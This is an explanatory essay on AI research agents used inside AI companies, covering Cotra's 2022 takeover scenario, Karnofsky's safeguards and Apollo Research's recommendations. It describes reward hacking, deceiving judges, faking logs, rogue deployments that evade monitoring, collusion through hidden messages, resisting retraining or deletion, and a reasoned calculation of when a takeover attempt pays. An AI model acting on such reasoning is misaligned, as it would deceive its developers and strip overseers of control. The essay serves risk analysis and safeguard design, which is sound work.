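# Mass use of AI research agents inside AI companies as the decisive stage of takeover scenarios

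## AI agents and their use inside the companies that build them

AI research agents are AI systems that carry out parts of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, without a person directing each step. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now use such agents in their own work. Some writers on AI risk regard this practice as the stage that would decide whether AI systems take over, gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra described one such scenario, in which a company uses copies of a single model to do its research and loses control of them. How seriously to take such a scenario depends a good deal on what an agent is and what a company lets it access.

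### From model to agent

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. On its own, the model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes many actions towards a task without a person prompting each one. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) credits Hannah Moran of Anthropic with a shorter definition: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

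*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program that runs the model builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Often the main product is the code the agent has changed on the machine, and the message only describes it.

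Codex sends the whole history each time because its requests are stateless, meaning the server that runs the model doesn't have to store anything about the task between steps. (When the history grows too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.) This helps explain how one model can run as thousands of agents at once. The weights contain nothing about a particular task, so any server that holds them can take the next step of any task. Each separately running session is a copy, or instance, of the model. A company that wants another thousand copies needs more chips but doesn't have to train anything.

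Copies of a model resemble each other far more than human colleagues do. They have the same weights, though they work from different text and choose their words partly at random. If training has left a model with a tendency to cheat on hard tasks, every copy has that tendency, including any copy the company assigns to check the others.

### How training can teach cheating

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. In broad terms, a model being trained to program attempts a task many times. A grading program scores each attempt, usually by running tests on the code, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

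The designers want code that works, but the grader checks only whether the code passes the tests, and code can pass without working. An attempt that deletes a failing test can get the same score as one that fixes the bug, and training then strengthens both. Getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) traces it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On that view, better graders help, but no grader captures the designers' aims perfectly, and with enough training a model will learn to exploit the difference.

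*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave agents a policy file with a stricter working definition of reward hacking, which covers any approach that gets a passing score without a correct, general solution. The practical test is whether the approach would still work on inputs the agent hasn't seen. The file's examples include changing what a test expects, detecting which test is running and returning a stored answer, and producing plausible output files without doing the computation. Faked computation is probably the most serious of these when the agent's job is research, because people may decide what to train next based on an experiment that was never run.

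Reward hacking is often only a nuisance, but a model may learn other bad behavior along with it. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in the company's own RL environments also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Such a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, takes this result as its starting point. Still, a disposition to pass tests by any means is far from a disposition to seize power, and linking the two takes further argument.

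### One research task, step by step

The harm a misaligned agent could do depends partly on its permissions, meaning the files, machines, credentials and networks its operators let it use. Even a modest research task requires quite a few permissions.

Suppose a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate documents from the training text would make a small model learn faster, and asks an agent to test this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In this example, the researcher decides what to work on, as people at OpenAI still mostly do, and the agent does the rest.

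The agent starts by opening the script that prepares the training text and the code that trains the model, so it needs read access to the company's code. Even read access can be risky, because the same codebase may hold the company's trade secrets and perhaps the software that oversees agents. The agent then writes a filter for duplicates, so it also needs permission to write files, ideally only in a folder of its own.

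Launching the experiment requires more access. Training a model takes more computing power than a laptop has, so the agent needs a network connection to the company's computing cluster, a credential that lets it start jobs there, and a share of the chips. Unless someone has limited that credential, the agent can also use it to start other jobs, including running another copy of a model if it can access the weights.

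Two training jobs now run, one with the filter and one without. The agent reads the logs and restarts any job that crashes. When both jobs finish, it scores the two models on the same test and compares them. It needs to run the scoring code and read the results, but it doesn't need to change the code. A careful company would withhold permission to do so, because an agent prone to reward hacking might otherwise improve the score without improving the model.

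Last, the agent reports to the researcher and, if the filter helped, proposes merging it into the shared codebase. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study of in-house AI use from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that best practice at the time was for a human engineer to review and approve such code. They doubted this would last, because agents may come to write code faster than people can read it.

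The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, is to grant only the minimum access a task requires. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a later Apollo report on loss of control, recommend it for AI systems, but it is hard to follow in practice. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks they can reach, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-running tool. Tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits. Narrow permissions also slow agents down, since an agent that lacks a permission it needs must stop and ask. *AI Behind Closed Doors* expects companies to be strongly tempted to widen access, because it makes agents better at difficult work. Stix and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, an agent could be able to read, alter and run its own weights and training code, the mechanisms that oversee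 it, or those of its successors.

Permissions limit what an agent can do. In monitoring, other AI systems and people review the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by AI reviewers and investigators, and then a human response.

Monitoring only reaches the agents that someone has connected to it, so a good deal of the thinking about takeover concerns agents that nobody has connected. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorted possible disasters by whether they involve a rogue deployment. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, uses the same term in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.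 In the example above, an agent would have created a small rogue deployment if it had used its cluster credential to start another agent that nobody had asked for and no monitor covered.

### Training runs, evaluations and everyday work

The duplicate-filter task is everyday work for staff. A researcher wants the answer, and the code and cluster are the company's real ones. Developers also run agents in training and in evaluations, and it makes a large difference which of these settings an agent misbehaves in.

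In a training run, the agent's tasks are practice, and nobody needs the programs it writes. It works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that ought to hold nothing of value. The score matters because it changes the model's weights, so a trick that works in training can become a habit that later copies of the model will carry into other settings.

In an evaluation, the developer or an outside group tests a model, without changing its weights, to learn what it can do or how it behaves. Because the setting is artificial, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and its good conduct is then weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Test tasks can also be faulty. After security incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests. The exercise can't be solved within the permitted scope, so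 it tests what a model does when it can't succeed within the rules.

Everyday work has neither of these peculiarities, but the agents doing it have real permissions. They can influence actual research by making a false report, or get into actual systems by misusing a credential.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that develops it, whether or not the public ever gets it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring of internal deployment separately from fixed evaluations and from monitoring during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* prescribes sandboxes for models during research, before internal deployment, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use them.

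However, the boundaries between the settings consist of software, and software has flaws. If a training container has an overlooked route to the internet, an agent inside it can do real damage, even though all its tasks are made up. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### Why companies use a model before the public does

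Some delay between a model's completion and its release is unavoidable, and companies use the model internally in the meantime. Stix and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. They give two reasons why the delay might lengthen, or why a company might never release its best model. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do part of their work may be worth more in-house than on sale. Second, a company that believes it is in a race has reason not to give rivals access to its strongest system.

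Staff may also use a different version of the model than customers do. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones, and which they don't offer to the public. Concern for its reputation gives a company less incentive to be careful with a model that only its own employees use than with one it sells. Much of this was conjecture in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because companies disclosed little about their internal practices.

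There is still a decent case for letting staff use a model before the public does, because they can find problems that customers would otherwise discover. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of a model that it built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

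Outside assessment mostly happens after a company has started using its agents internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current standard as a risk assessment of a single model at the time of its public deployment. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, the assessment comes six months late, and if the company never releases the model, there is no assessment. Such an assessment also covers too little, because whether agents could start a rogue deployment depends on the credentials they hold and how well the company watches them, and these can change from week to week while the model stays the same. METR therefore designed its own 2026 exercise to assess companies rather than models, and to be repeated periodically.

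Release-time checks can also miss the problems they are meant to find. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. OpenAI has since argued for starting earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL training run.

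### What would make the stage decisive

Definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether the loss must be permanent, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues found when they compared them. In the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, control is lost when AI systems operate outside it "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no such condition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues use a graded scheme in which some events are fairly easy to contain, some are difficult and costly but still possible to contain, and the worst are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

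The decisive stage of a takeover scenario is the period after which people could no longer reverse a loss of control. It need not be when the takeover becomes visible or when most of the harm occurs. If a company finds a rogue deployment and shuts it down, the incident is serious, but the decisive stage had not yet passed. If the agents could survive a determined effort to remove them, or could put their own aims into models that the company and its customers will later trust, people might lose the ability to regain control well before anyone outside the company noticed.

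Agents that do AI research are a special case because they can affect later AI systems as well as the company that uses them. They may write the training code for the next model, for example, or repair the monitor that will watch it. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. If a misaligned model sabotaged that work undetected, its successor could inherit the fault along with greater abilities and quite possibly wider permissions.

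## The 2022 scenario of a company run on copies of one model

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022) describes how AI systems that do research on their own might take over. Models at the time, such as GPT-3, were nowhere near doing this. In the scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains one powerful model, Alex, and then sets a huge number of copies of it to work on science and technology. Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to cause an explosion in scientific and technological progress. She now works at METR and previously led the technical AI safety programme at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*.

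### What Cotra assumed, and why

Cotra thought a takeover more likely than not if three assumptions all held. The "racing forward" assumption is that AI companies train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined. The "HFDT scales far" assumption is that human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), applied to larger models and harder tasks, would be enough to produce AI that does frontier research on its own. HFDT is RL on a wide variety of hard tasks, scored partly by human judges and partly by automatic measures. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day but take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

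Cotra considered the scaling assumption plausible, but she adopted the other two without believing them. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of a takeover soon turned to how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to know first what would happen if they did nothing special. Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, was to discuss possible safeguards in later posts. Refuting her argument would therefore require a reason to think that Magma would be fine without extra precautions, not just evidence that real companies take more of them.

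She was still fairly pessimistic about racing. She expected that if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and everyone else would feel some pressure to build it first. The least cautious developers would then pull ahead, and the naive safety effort might describe them quite well.

"This is not my mainline picture of how transformative AI will be developed," Cotra wrote of the story. She expected slower progress, with work divided among more specialised models and years of continuous training, mostly on real work. Change is more abrupt in Magma's world, which she often imagined in the late 2020s, as copies of a single general-purpose "scientist model" pack decades of innovation into months. She thought that transformative AI had a more than 5% chance of arriving within ten years, that an early arrival would look more like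 the story, and that the argument would mostly carry over to slower scenarios. In a comment under the essay, she put her overall probability of doom from AI at about 25%, well below the probability she gave for doom in Magma's world.

### How Magma trains Alex

Magma wants Alex to do anything a human scientist could do at a computer, such as reading papers, sending emails, writing code and training further models. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text and video, and then to imitate what people do at their computers. Magma then trains it with RL on tasks such as solving maths problems, playing games, writing software and advising on business decisions. Each attempt gets a score, which Cotra calls its reward.

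All these techniques existed in 2022. Cotra called the combination a baseline because a team with enough chips, and enough money to pay the judges, could have started right away. The project would have been enormous, but it would not have required a fundamentally new method.

Magma's safety work follows the same pattern. When staff notice that Alex answers certain questions deceptively, they train it on similar questions, penalise deceptive answers, and then test it on questions it hasn't seen. Cotra grants that this works, and in her scenario Magma eventually can't devise any test on which Alex behaves deceitfully, illegally or harmfully. The danger she describes comes from a model that has passed every test, so more tests of the same kind can't show whether she is right.

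### Playing the training game

Cotra argues that by the end of training, Alex would understand its own situation very well, which she calls situational awareness. Magma wants Alex to automate AI research, among other things, and that work requires detailed knowledge of how training and reward systems operate. Alex would also have received an enormous amount of human feedback, which contains a lot of information about what the judges like, believe and tend to miss. Cotra compares Alex to a law firm associate who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner.

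An honest model loses reward when its judges are mistaken. Cotra imagines a version of Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If it discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding this than for reporting it. Modern judges presumably make errors they can't see either. They also respond to flattery, notice some parts of a job more than others, and underrate harms that are slow or thinly spread.

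Cotra calls the strategy that exploits all this "playing the training game". A model that plays it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its trainers, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever that conflicts with reward. The idea is broader than reward hacking. On most tasks, the model does exactly what its trainers hoped for, such as answering honestly on a test of honesty, because that earns the most reward.

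If judges err on a fraction p of tasks, and exploiting an error gains d points on average after any penalties, then an honest model scores p × d points lower per task on average than a model that plays the game, since the two score the same on all other tasks. Better judging makes p smaller, but training still favors playing the game unless p reaches zero, in which case the two strategies score the same.

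In an appendix, Cotra considers the ordinary remedies and concludes that each would change how Alex tries to please its judges but wouldn't stop it from trying. Magma could hire wiser judges, but Alex could then tailor its answers to them, and even the wisest judges can be wrong, as the Church's best scholars were about the Sun in the 1400s. Magma could require Alex to justify its answers. That helps in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, but much less in economics or policy, where flawed arguments often persuade people. Magma could also vary the judges so that their biases might cancel out, but flattery works on nearly everyone, and varied training gives a model more practice at working out what a new situation rewards.

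Staged temptations look more promising. Magma could let Alex find an apparent flaw in the website where judges enter their scores, and penalise it heavily for exploiting the flaw. Alex would then probably avoid many similar flaws, since any of them might be a test. However, a model that does original research will learn things that no human knows. If Alex needed its own discoveries to recognise a flaw in a computer system, it can be fairly sure that nobody planted the flaw.

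Cotra worried about how a model with this strategy would behave once it had much more freedom. She didn't claim that the strategy makes Alex very dangerous in the lab, since employees, advertisers and politicians routinely slant the truth for their audiences without bringing down society.

### The line between lab and deployment

Cotra divides the story into a lab phase and a deployment phase. In the lab phase, Alex runs on Magma's servers without free access to the internet, and engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. In the deployment phase, Alex's copies act on the outside world, while Magma continues to train Alex on the results of their work. The copies run in Magma's own data centre and work on whatever helps its business, such as chips, robots and software for training AI. Much of the story could therefore happen during internal deployment, without a public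 release.

In reality, Cotra mainly expected no real boundary between deploying today's model and training tomorrow's. She also thought it more plausible that Magma would already have used weaker predecessors of Alex to speed up its research, though she wasn't convinced that this would make things much safer. In a footnote, she added that Alex might well escape during the lab phase. The story leaves out that possibility, so she considered the real risk greater.

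Magma has a last day on which Alex is still confined, and its managers could in principle use that day to decide whether to go ahead. At a company whose agents already help to train their successors, people have less of a chance to stop because there is no such day.

### Research that produces more copies

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies and gives them internet access. Each copy works much faster than a person. Cotra supports this with a rough calculation about the A100, a leading AI chip of the time. On her assumptions, storing a network with as much information as a human brain would take about a thousand A100s, which would have enough computing power to run it roughly a hundred times as fast as the brain.

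The copies' research then increases their number and ability. More efficient chips let Magma run more copies on the same budget, and it buys more chips with profits from new products or from trading. Research on AI itself makes each copy cheaper to run or more capable, and Magma can apply a software improvement to all the copies almost at once. The larger and more capable workforce does more research, which enlarges and improves it again. In the story, this recursive self-improvement turns the data centre into what Cotra calls a "virtual civilization", with science and technology ahead of the human one.

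Magma's researchers soon can't follow the work. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They still train Alex with rewards, but they can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising or people seem better off, because they no longer know enough to assess the decisions behind them. Alex could now earn more reward by making the results look good, for instance by inventing logs and bug reports, and it would itself have written almost all the code in the data centre.

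### Why a takeover becomes the best strategy

Cotra argues that at this point seizing control would serve nearly any motive Alex might have. Suppose Alex generalises in the most straightforward way and goes on maximising reward. People can't give it the maximum all the time, since training works only if better results earn more. If the copies controlled the reward system themselves, they could set every reward to the maximum. People would try to take the system back, so the copies would have to defend it, which is why Cotra expects an uprising or a coup.

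Cotra doesn't put numbers on the choice, but it can be written as an inequality. Let H be the reward Alex can expect if it keeps serving Magma, M the reward from permanent control, F the reward after a failed attempt, and q the chance of success. An attempt has the higher expected reward when q is greater than (H − F) / (M − F). With illustrative values of M = 100, H = 80 and F = 0, Alex would wait until its chance of success passed 80%. If Magma caught an early attempt and responded with penalties heavy enough to lower F to −100, Alex would wait until the chance passed 90%. Cotra concludes that such penalties would mostly select for patience. Researchers would see fewer warning signs, while the odds of a successful attempt kept rising with Alex's abilities.

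Alex might not care about reward itself. Training could have given it a mix of drives that correlated with reward during training, much as evolution selected people for leaving descendants but left them wanting companionship, money and prestige. Cotra found this very plausible but not very reassuring. Whatever the drives are, Magma could retrain Alex to remove them or delete the copies that have them, so Alex could probably satisfy them better if Magma no longer had control over it.

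Cotra sees a benevolent Alex as the main way the story could end well. But training would have penalised simple, open benevolence whenever the judges didn't want to hear the truth. A benevolent model that came through training must have been as good as any other at doing what the judges rewarded, so later training would not have favoured benevolence over the many other aims that lead to the same behaviour. She also doesn't expect moral scruples to hold Alex back, and points out that people under the near-absolute control of a group that didn't share their values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel.

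The argument about other motives is looser than the argument about reward. It holds only if the model's aims extend well beyond its current task, because a model that cares only about finishing today's experiment has little to gain from a takeover next year. The copies must also work together. Cotra mostly treats them as a single party, which is reasonable if identical weights give them identical aims, but copies that each wanted reward for themselves might become rivals.

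### How many copies a company could run

The number of copies follows from the cost of training, since the chips that trained a model can afterwards run it. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (June 2022) includes an illustrative calculation. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level model would take 10^30 operations to train and that one copy would take 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run the model for

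10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 3.2 × 10^8 years of work, or 320 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky rounds it to 300 million years in a footnote and to "several hundred million copies" in the main text. He says this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The second comparison is right, since there were about 5 billion people of working age and 320 million is about 6% of that. The figure is also much larger than Cotra's "hundreds of thousands or millions".

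The number of copies Magma can run at once depends on how long training took. If Magma spread the 10^30 operations over a year, the same chips could run 320 million copies at once. If training took three months, Magma must have had four times as many chips and could run about 1.3 billion copies. With the computing power for 320 million copies, it could instead run 3.2 million that each work a hundred times as fast.

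Both inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky took them from an earlier report by Cotra on the computing power that transformative AI might require, and chose values that suit an arrival around 2036. His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is about a tenth of that report's central estimate. Using the central estimate, with the training figure unchanged, reduces the result to 32 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using central estimates for both inputs would give a higher result than his, because the training figure would rise as well. The calculation also assumes that the company still has the chips when training ends, or can afford to rent them again.

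Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. He set aside why they would try and assumed that they coordinate against humans. He said little about how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could email each other.

Karnofsky agreed that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the servers, but he thought a large population of them would find a way round this. They might recruit human allies to rent servers elsewhere. Or they might exploit security holes in the company's systems and fake the records, so that they appear to be working for the company while they use its servers as a headquarters. METR would now call the second approach a rogue deployment, and it could begin without any help from outside the company.

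### Objections and replies

Many readers objected to Cotra's argument on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on RL theory, asked why a trained model would come to value reward at all. Reward changes the model's weights, but the model need not want it. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues this at length using the example of an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led the AI to bin the rubbish, and those computations were probably about rubbish. Even when the AI learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button.

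Cotra replied that she was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for its own sake. She argued that a model that works out how to get the most reward will outscore one that always does the nice thing, so training selects for that behaviour whatever the model's motives are. Turner asked what would do the selecting, since Magma's designers would be unlikely to discard an impressive model over one missed reward. Cotra answered that she meant gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training.

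Turner seems to weaken the picture of Alex fighting for a number in a database. But Cotra had a separate argument for models with other motives, and a remark by Quintin Pope in one of Turner's footnotes supports it. Pope thought the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Still, Turner's account makes a good outcome easier to imagine than Cotra's does. If training mainly instils the habits it rewards, Alex's drives could turn out fairly close to what Magma wanted.

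A commenter under the name Not Relevant pressed this possibility, arguing that Alex learns habits that please people before it understands its situation, and that training does little to replace them because they keep working afterwards. Cotra disagreed, arguing that in nearly every complex task a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about the reward and being slightly less than forthright. Not Relevant found this "pretty convincing" but still wondered whether thinking about reward would dominate the model's motives or just be one of them, which neither of them could test in 2022.

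Peter McCluskey doubted that Alex would look far enough ahead, because a company in a hurry will prefer quick training, which should produce a model that cares about near-term results. Cotra expected Magma to edit rewards retroactively. If a business plan scores well and then fails six months later, Magma can lower the score and train on the correction, and Alex would learn to act with the final score in mind. McCluskey accepted that a concern for outcomes months away would come fairly close to what a major danger requires. Carl Shulman pointed out that such a model might even worry about AI systems that take over without its help, since they could rewrite its past rewards as a punishment. Cotra thought retroactive editing was natural for a company, but this part of her case depends on a practice that a company could choose to avoid.

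The commenter Shiroe complained that Cotra could name hardly any realistic experiment that would change her mind. She had written that the models of 2022 were too weak to play the training game, and that studying them was a bit like predicting the behaviour of human invaders from experiments on mice. Researchers could have shifted her view by repeatedly and correctly predicting that training would steer a model away from a rewarding behaviour it was capable of. Cotra replied that the problem was not hopeless and listed a good deal of experimental work that could reduce the risk. The complaint was fair in 2022, but it has less force for models that can recognise tests, because researchers can study how such models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

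Some readers questioned whether Alex would need to take over the world. One suggested that controlling the data centre, or Magma, would be enough to secure its reward. Cotra had partly answered this in her essay, where she wrote that people would try to take the data centre back. When another reader, greg, asked why a godlike AI would bother with humans, she said she wasn't assuming extermination. She used "takeover" to mean the steps AI systems would take, while still vulnerable, to make sure people couldn't regain control. She expected some violence, possibly no worse than when one human society has colonised another. By August 2026, Platformer reported, she was describing control of the AI company as a first step towards a wider takeover.

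One reader, taking the viewpoint of an optimistic AI researcher, found deployment the least believable part of the story. The reader argued that executives at large technology companies were already terrified of releasing open-ended models because of liability and bad publicity, so it was hard to imagine them letting a "virtual civilization" loose. But those fears mainly concern products used by outside customers, who might sue or complain, and Magma's copies work largely for Magma itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since put agents to work on their own research.

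## Safeguards recommended for this stage from 2022 to 2025

Cotra's argument assumed that Magma would take only basic precautions against a takeover. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, asked what the same company could do if it took the danger seriously. In his scenario, Magma expects to build transformative AI within a year and has six months to two years to take special measures before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. By 2025, when companies had begun to use agents in their own research, Apollo Research and METR were making recommendations for real companies.

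### Better feedback and harder tests

In Cotra's story, the trouble starts when judges reward the wrong behaviour, so Karnofsky wanted more accurate feedback. A person who can't assess a long program might be able to assess it in small pieces. Two AI systems could argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. Magma could also spend far more time on each judgment, and impose especially heavy penalties when it catches cheating that is hard to detect. He didn't think even perfect feedback would remove the danger, because nobody knows how a model will generalise from training to a situation in which it could really take control.

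Magma could therefore make heavy use of staged temptations like those Cotra considered. In Karnofsky's example, the first of five rounds of training deals with bad behaviour in about 1% of cases, the second with the worst 1% of those, and so on, down to one case in ten billion (0.01^5). He warns that the risk in actual use could still be much higher, because a real chance to disempower people may look unlike anything in training.

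For testing, Karnofsky proposes random audits, in which Magma takes work that has already passed its normal checks and examines it with, say, a hundred times the usual effort. Auditing 1% of its agents' work this way would roughly double Magma's total reviewing effort (0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99). Audits would be much better at catching repeated sabotage than a single well-chosen act. An agent that sabotaged a hundred separate pieces of work would have about a 63% chance of having at least one audited, while an agent that sabotaged only one would have a 1% chance.

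Magma's response to a bad audit result matters as much as the audit. Karnofsky wanted Magma to conclude that its methods were failing, look for fundamental improvements and warn other developers, rather than just penalise the behaviour, as it does in Cotra's story.

He also suggested a test that doesn't punish the model. Magma puts an AI system in a virtual environment that it could seize control of, and commits to spending $10 million on running the environment before shutting everything down, whatever the system does. This gives a system that wants control a reason to seize it and reveal itself. The system might still behave well in the hope that some later AI system will reward it, but that is much less certain than getting $10 million of resources now. The test is only suitable for systems too weak to escape.

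### Limited systems and systems that check one another

Magma could make some of its AI systems less dangerous by making them less capable. Karnofsky's examples include systems that have little information about their own situation and systems that pursue only immediate results. Another option is to reward a system for plans that people approve of, and rarely or never for the plans' results. An agent trained this way is rewarded for proposing a sensible experiment, so faking the result wouldn't increase its reward. But it learns less from what works, which is a serious drawback in research.

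Karnofsky also recommended limiting what the stronger systems do. Magma might ask an agent for a guide to developing a technology, which people and other AI systems can check, instead of telling it to develop and manufacture the technology. It might keep systems off the internet during training. And it might prevent AI systems from building improved successors until it is confident that it can supervise them, which would interrupt recursive self-improvement at the point where people lose track of it.

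The central element of Karnofsky's plan was to have AI systems check one another. A checker can examine far more work than people can, and it may notice chances for deception that would not occur to a person. But Karnofsky saw several ways this could fail. If one system accuses another of lying, a person has to decide which to believe, and the more persuasive system may be the dishonest one. The systems might also collude, either through hidden messages or just because they share an aim that a takeover would serve, and a single period of successful collusion could be enough to corrupt later training. Checks that work at first might also stop working as the systems become more capable.

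His remedy was for Magma to give its systems varied abilities, information and incentives, so that a misaligned system can't be sure which checkers will go along with it. The checks don't have to be perfect, since even a modestly higher chance of getting caught makes an attempt less attractive. But a company that runs its research on copies of one model gives up much of this variety, and a company in a hurry may not want to make the choices that keep the method strong.

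One commenter, Rohit, thought most of these safeguards were ordinary software quality assurance under anthropomorphic names, and sensible for that reason, though he found the doomsday scenarios speculative. The comparison holds for audits and security work but is weaker for collusion, since ordinary software doesn't look for ways to get past its testers.

### When to deploy

In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Karnofsky examined the deployment problem, which is how and when to build and use powerful AI while unsure whether it is safe and how close others are to deploying their own. Magma, his hypothetical AI company, faces what he calls action risk, meaning that its own systems may take over if it goes ahead. It also faces inaction risk, because a less careful developer may go ahead instead if Magma holds back.

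He divides the period into three phases. In the first, Magma doesn't yet have a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, so it concentrates on alignment and security, seeks agreements with competitors to reduce the pressure to race, and shares evidence about the danger. In the second, Magma has such a system and uses it to protect the world from other developers' unsafe systems, for example by finding security holes and improving alignment methods. The third begins when the risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI has become very low. An outside body, which he calls IAIA, would monitor AI projects throughout and try to get dangerous ones shut down. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency created by treaty.

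Karnofsky hoped that AI systems would do much of the work of aligning their successors, and he didn't advise Magma to keep them out of its research. His plan for avoiding a takeover therefore relies on the same practice that leads to one in Cotra's story. The plan's success depends on whether Magma can tell that the first phase is over. Inaction risk is also a convenient argument for any company that considers itself the careful one, and Karnofsky acknowledged that a developer might be biased towards thinking it should act first.

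He expected good safeguards to cost more than a company could justify if its only aim were to sell a useful product. Extra staff or agents also couldn't speed some of them up much. For example, AI systems might quickly find and fix individual security holes, but a secure operating system would take far longer to develop. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%, and one of his main uncertainties was how cautious the companies would be.

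### Apollo Research on use behind closed doors

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, covers the period before a model's release. Stix and colleagues note that a model may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions inside a company, and they also point to a lack of testing. Companies may discover what a system can do, and where it fails, only after staff depend on it.

Who has access also matters. A company might give a new system to everyone, including contractors, or only to one team or a few executives. A smaller group means fewer people who could misuse the system, but also fewer who could notice misuse and object. Employees may be able to change the standing instructions that a system receives before each request, and could use them to make it serve their own interests. Stix and colleagues mention a milder real case, in which xAI's Grok 3 had instructions to ignore sources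 that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They add that staff may create modified versions of a model that the company finds hard to track.

The first of the two main threats that Stix and colleagues describe is a misaligned system inside the research process. They are particularly worried about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned aims. Such a system might sabotage safety research, gradually gather computing power, or deliberately do badly on a test of weapons knowledge to avoid extra safeguards. The evidence for scheming in 2025 was limited. Researchers had seen some incompetent forms of it in controlled settings, and Stix and colleagues extrapolated from these to much more capable systems.

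The second threat is that a company, or a few people within it, could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They argue that the resulting lead in technology and wealth could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. This could happen without a misaligned system, because a perfectly obedient one would be enough. Monitoring that reports only to the company's leaders would not restrain them.

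For a model of how to respond, Stix and colleagues looked at rules for other dangerous research, especially on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. These commonly require risk assessment, limits on internal access, and disclosure of safety information to selected parties. Their five recommendations for AI companies follow a similar pattern:

- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal deployment, and test for scheming and prepare controls before internal use begins.
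- Usage policies should set out who may use a system and on what conditions, with wider access only for those who need it.
- An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board should supervise decisions and enforce the policies, using both technical monitoring and human review.
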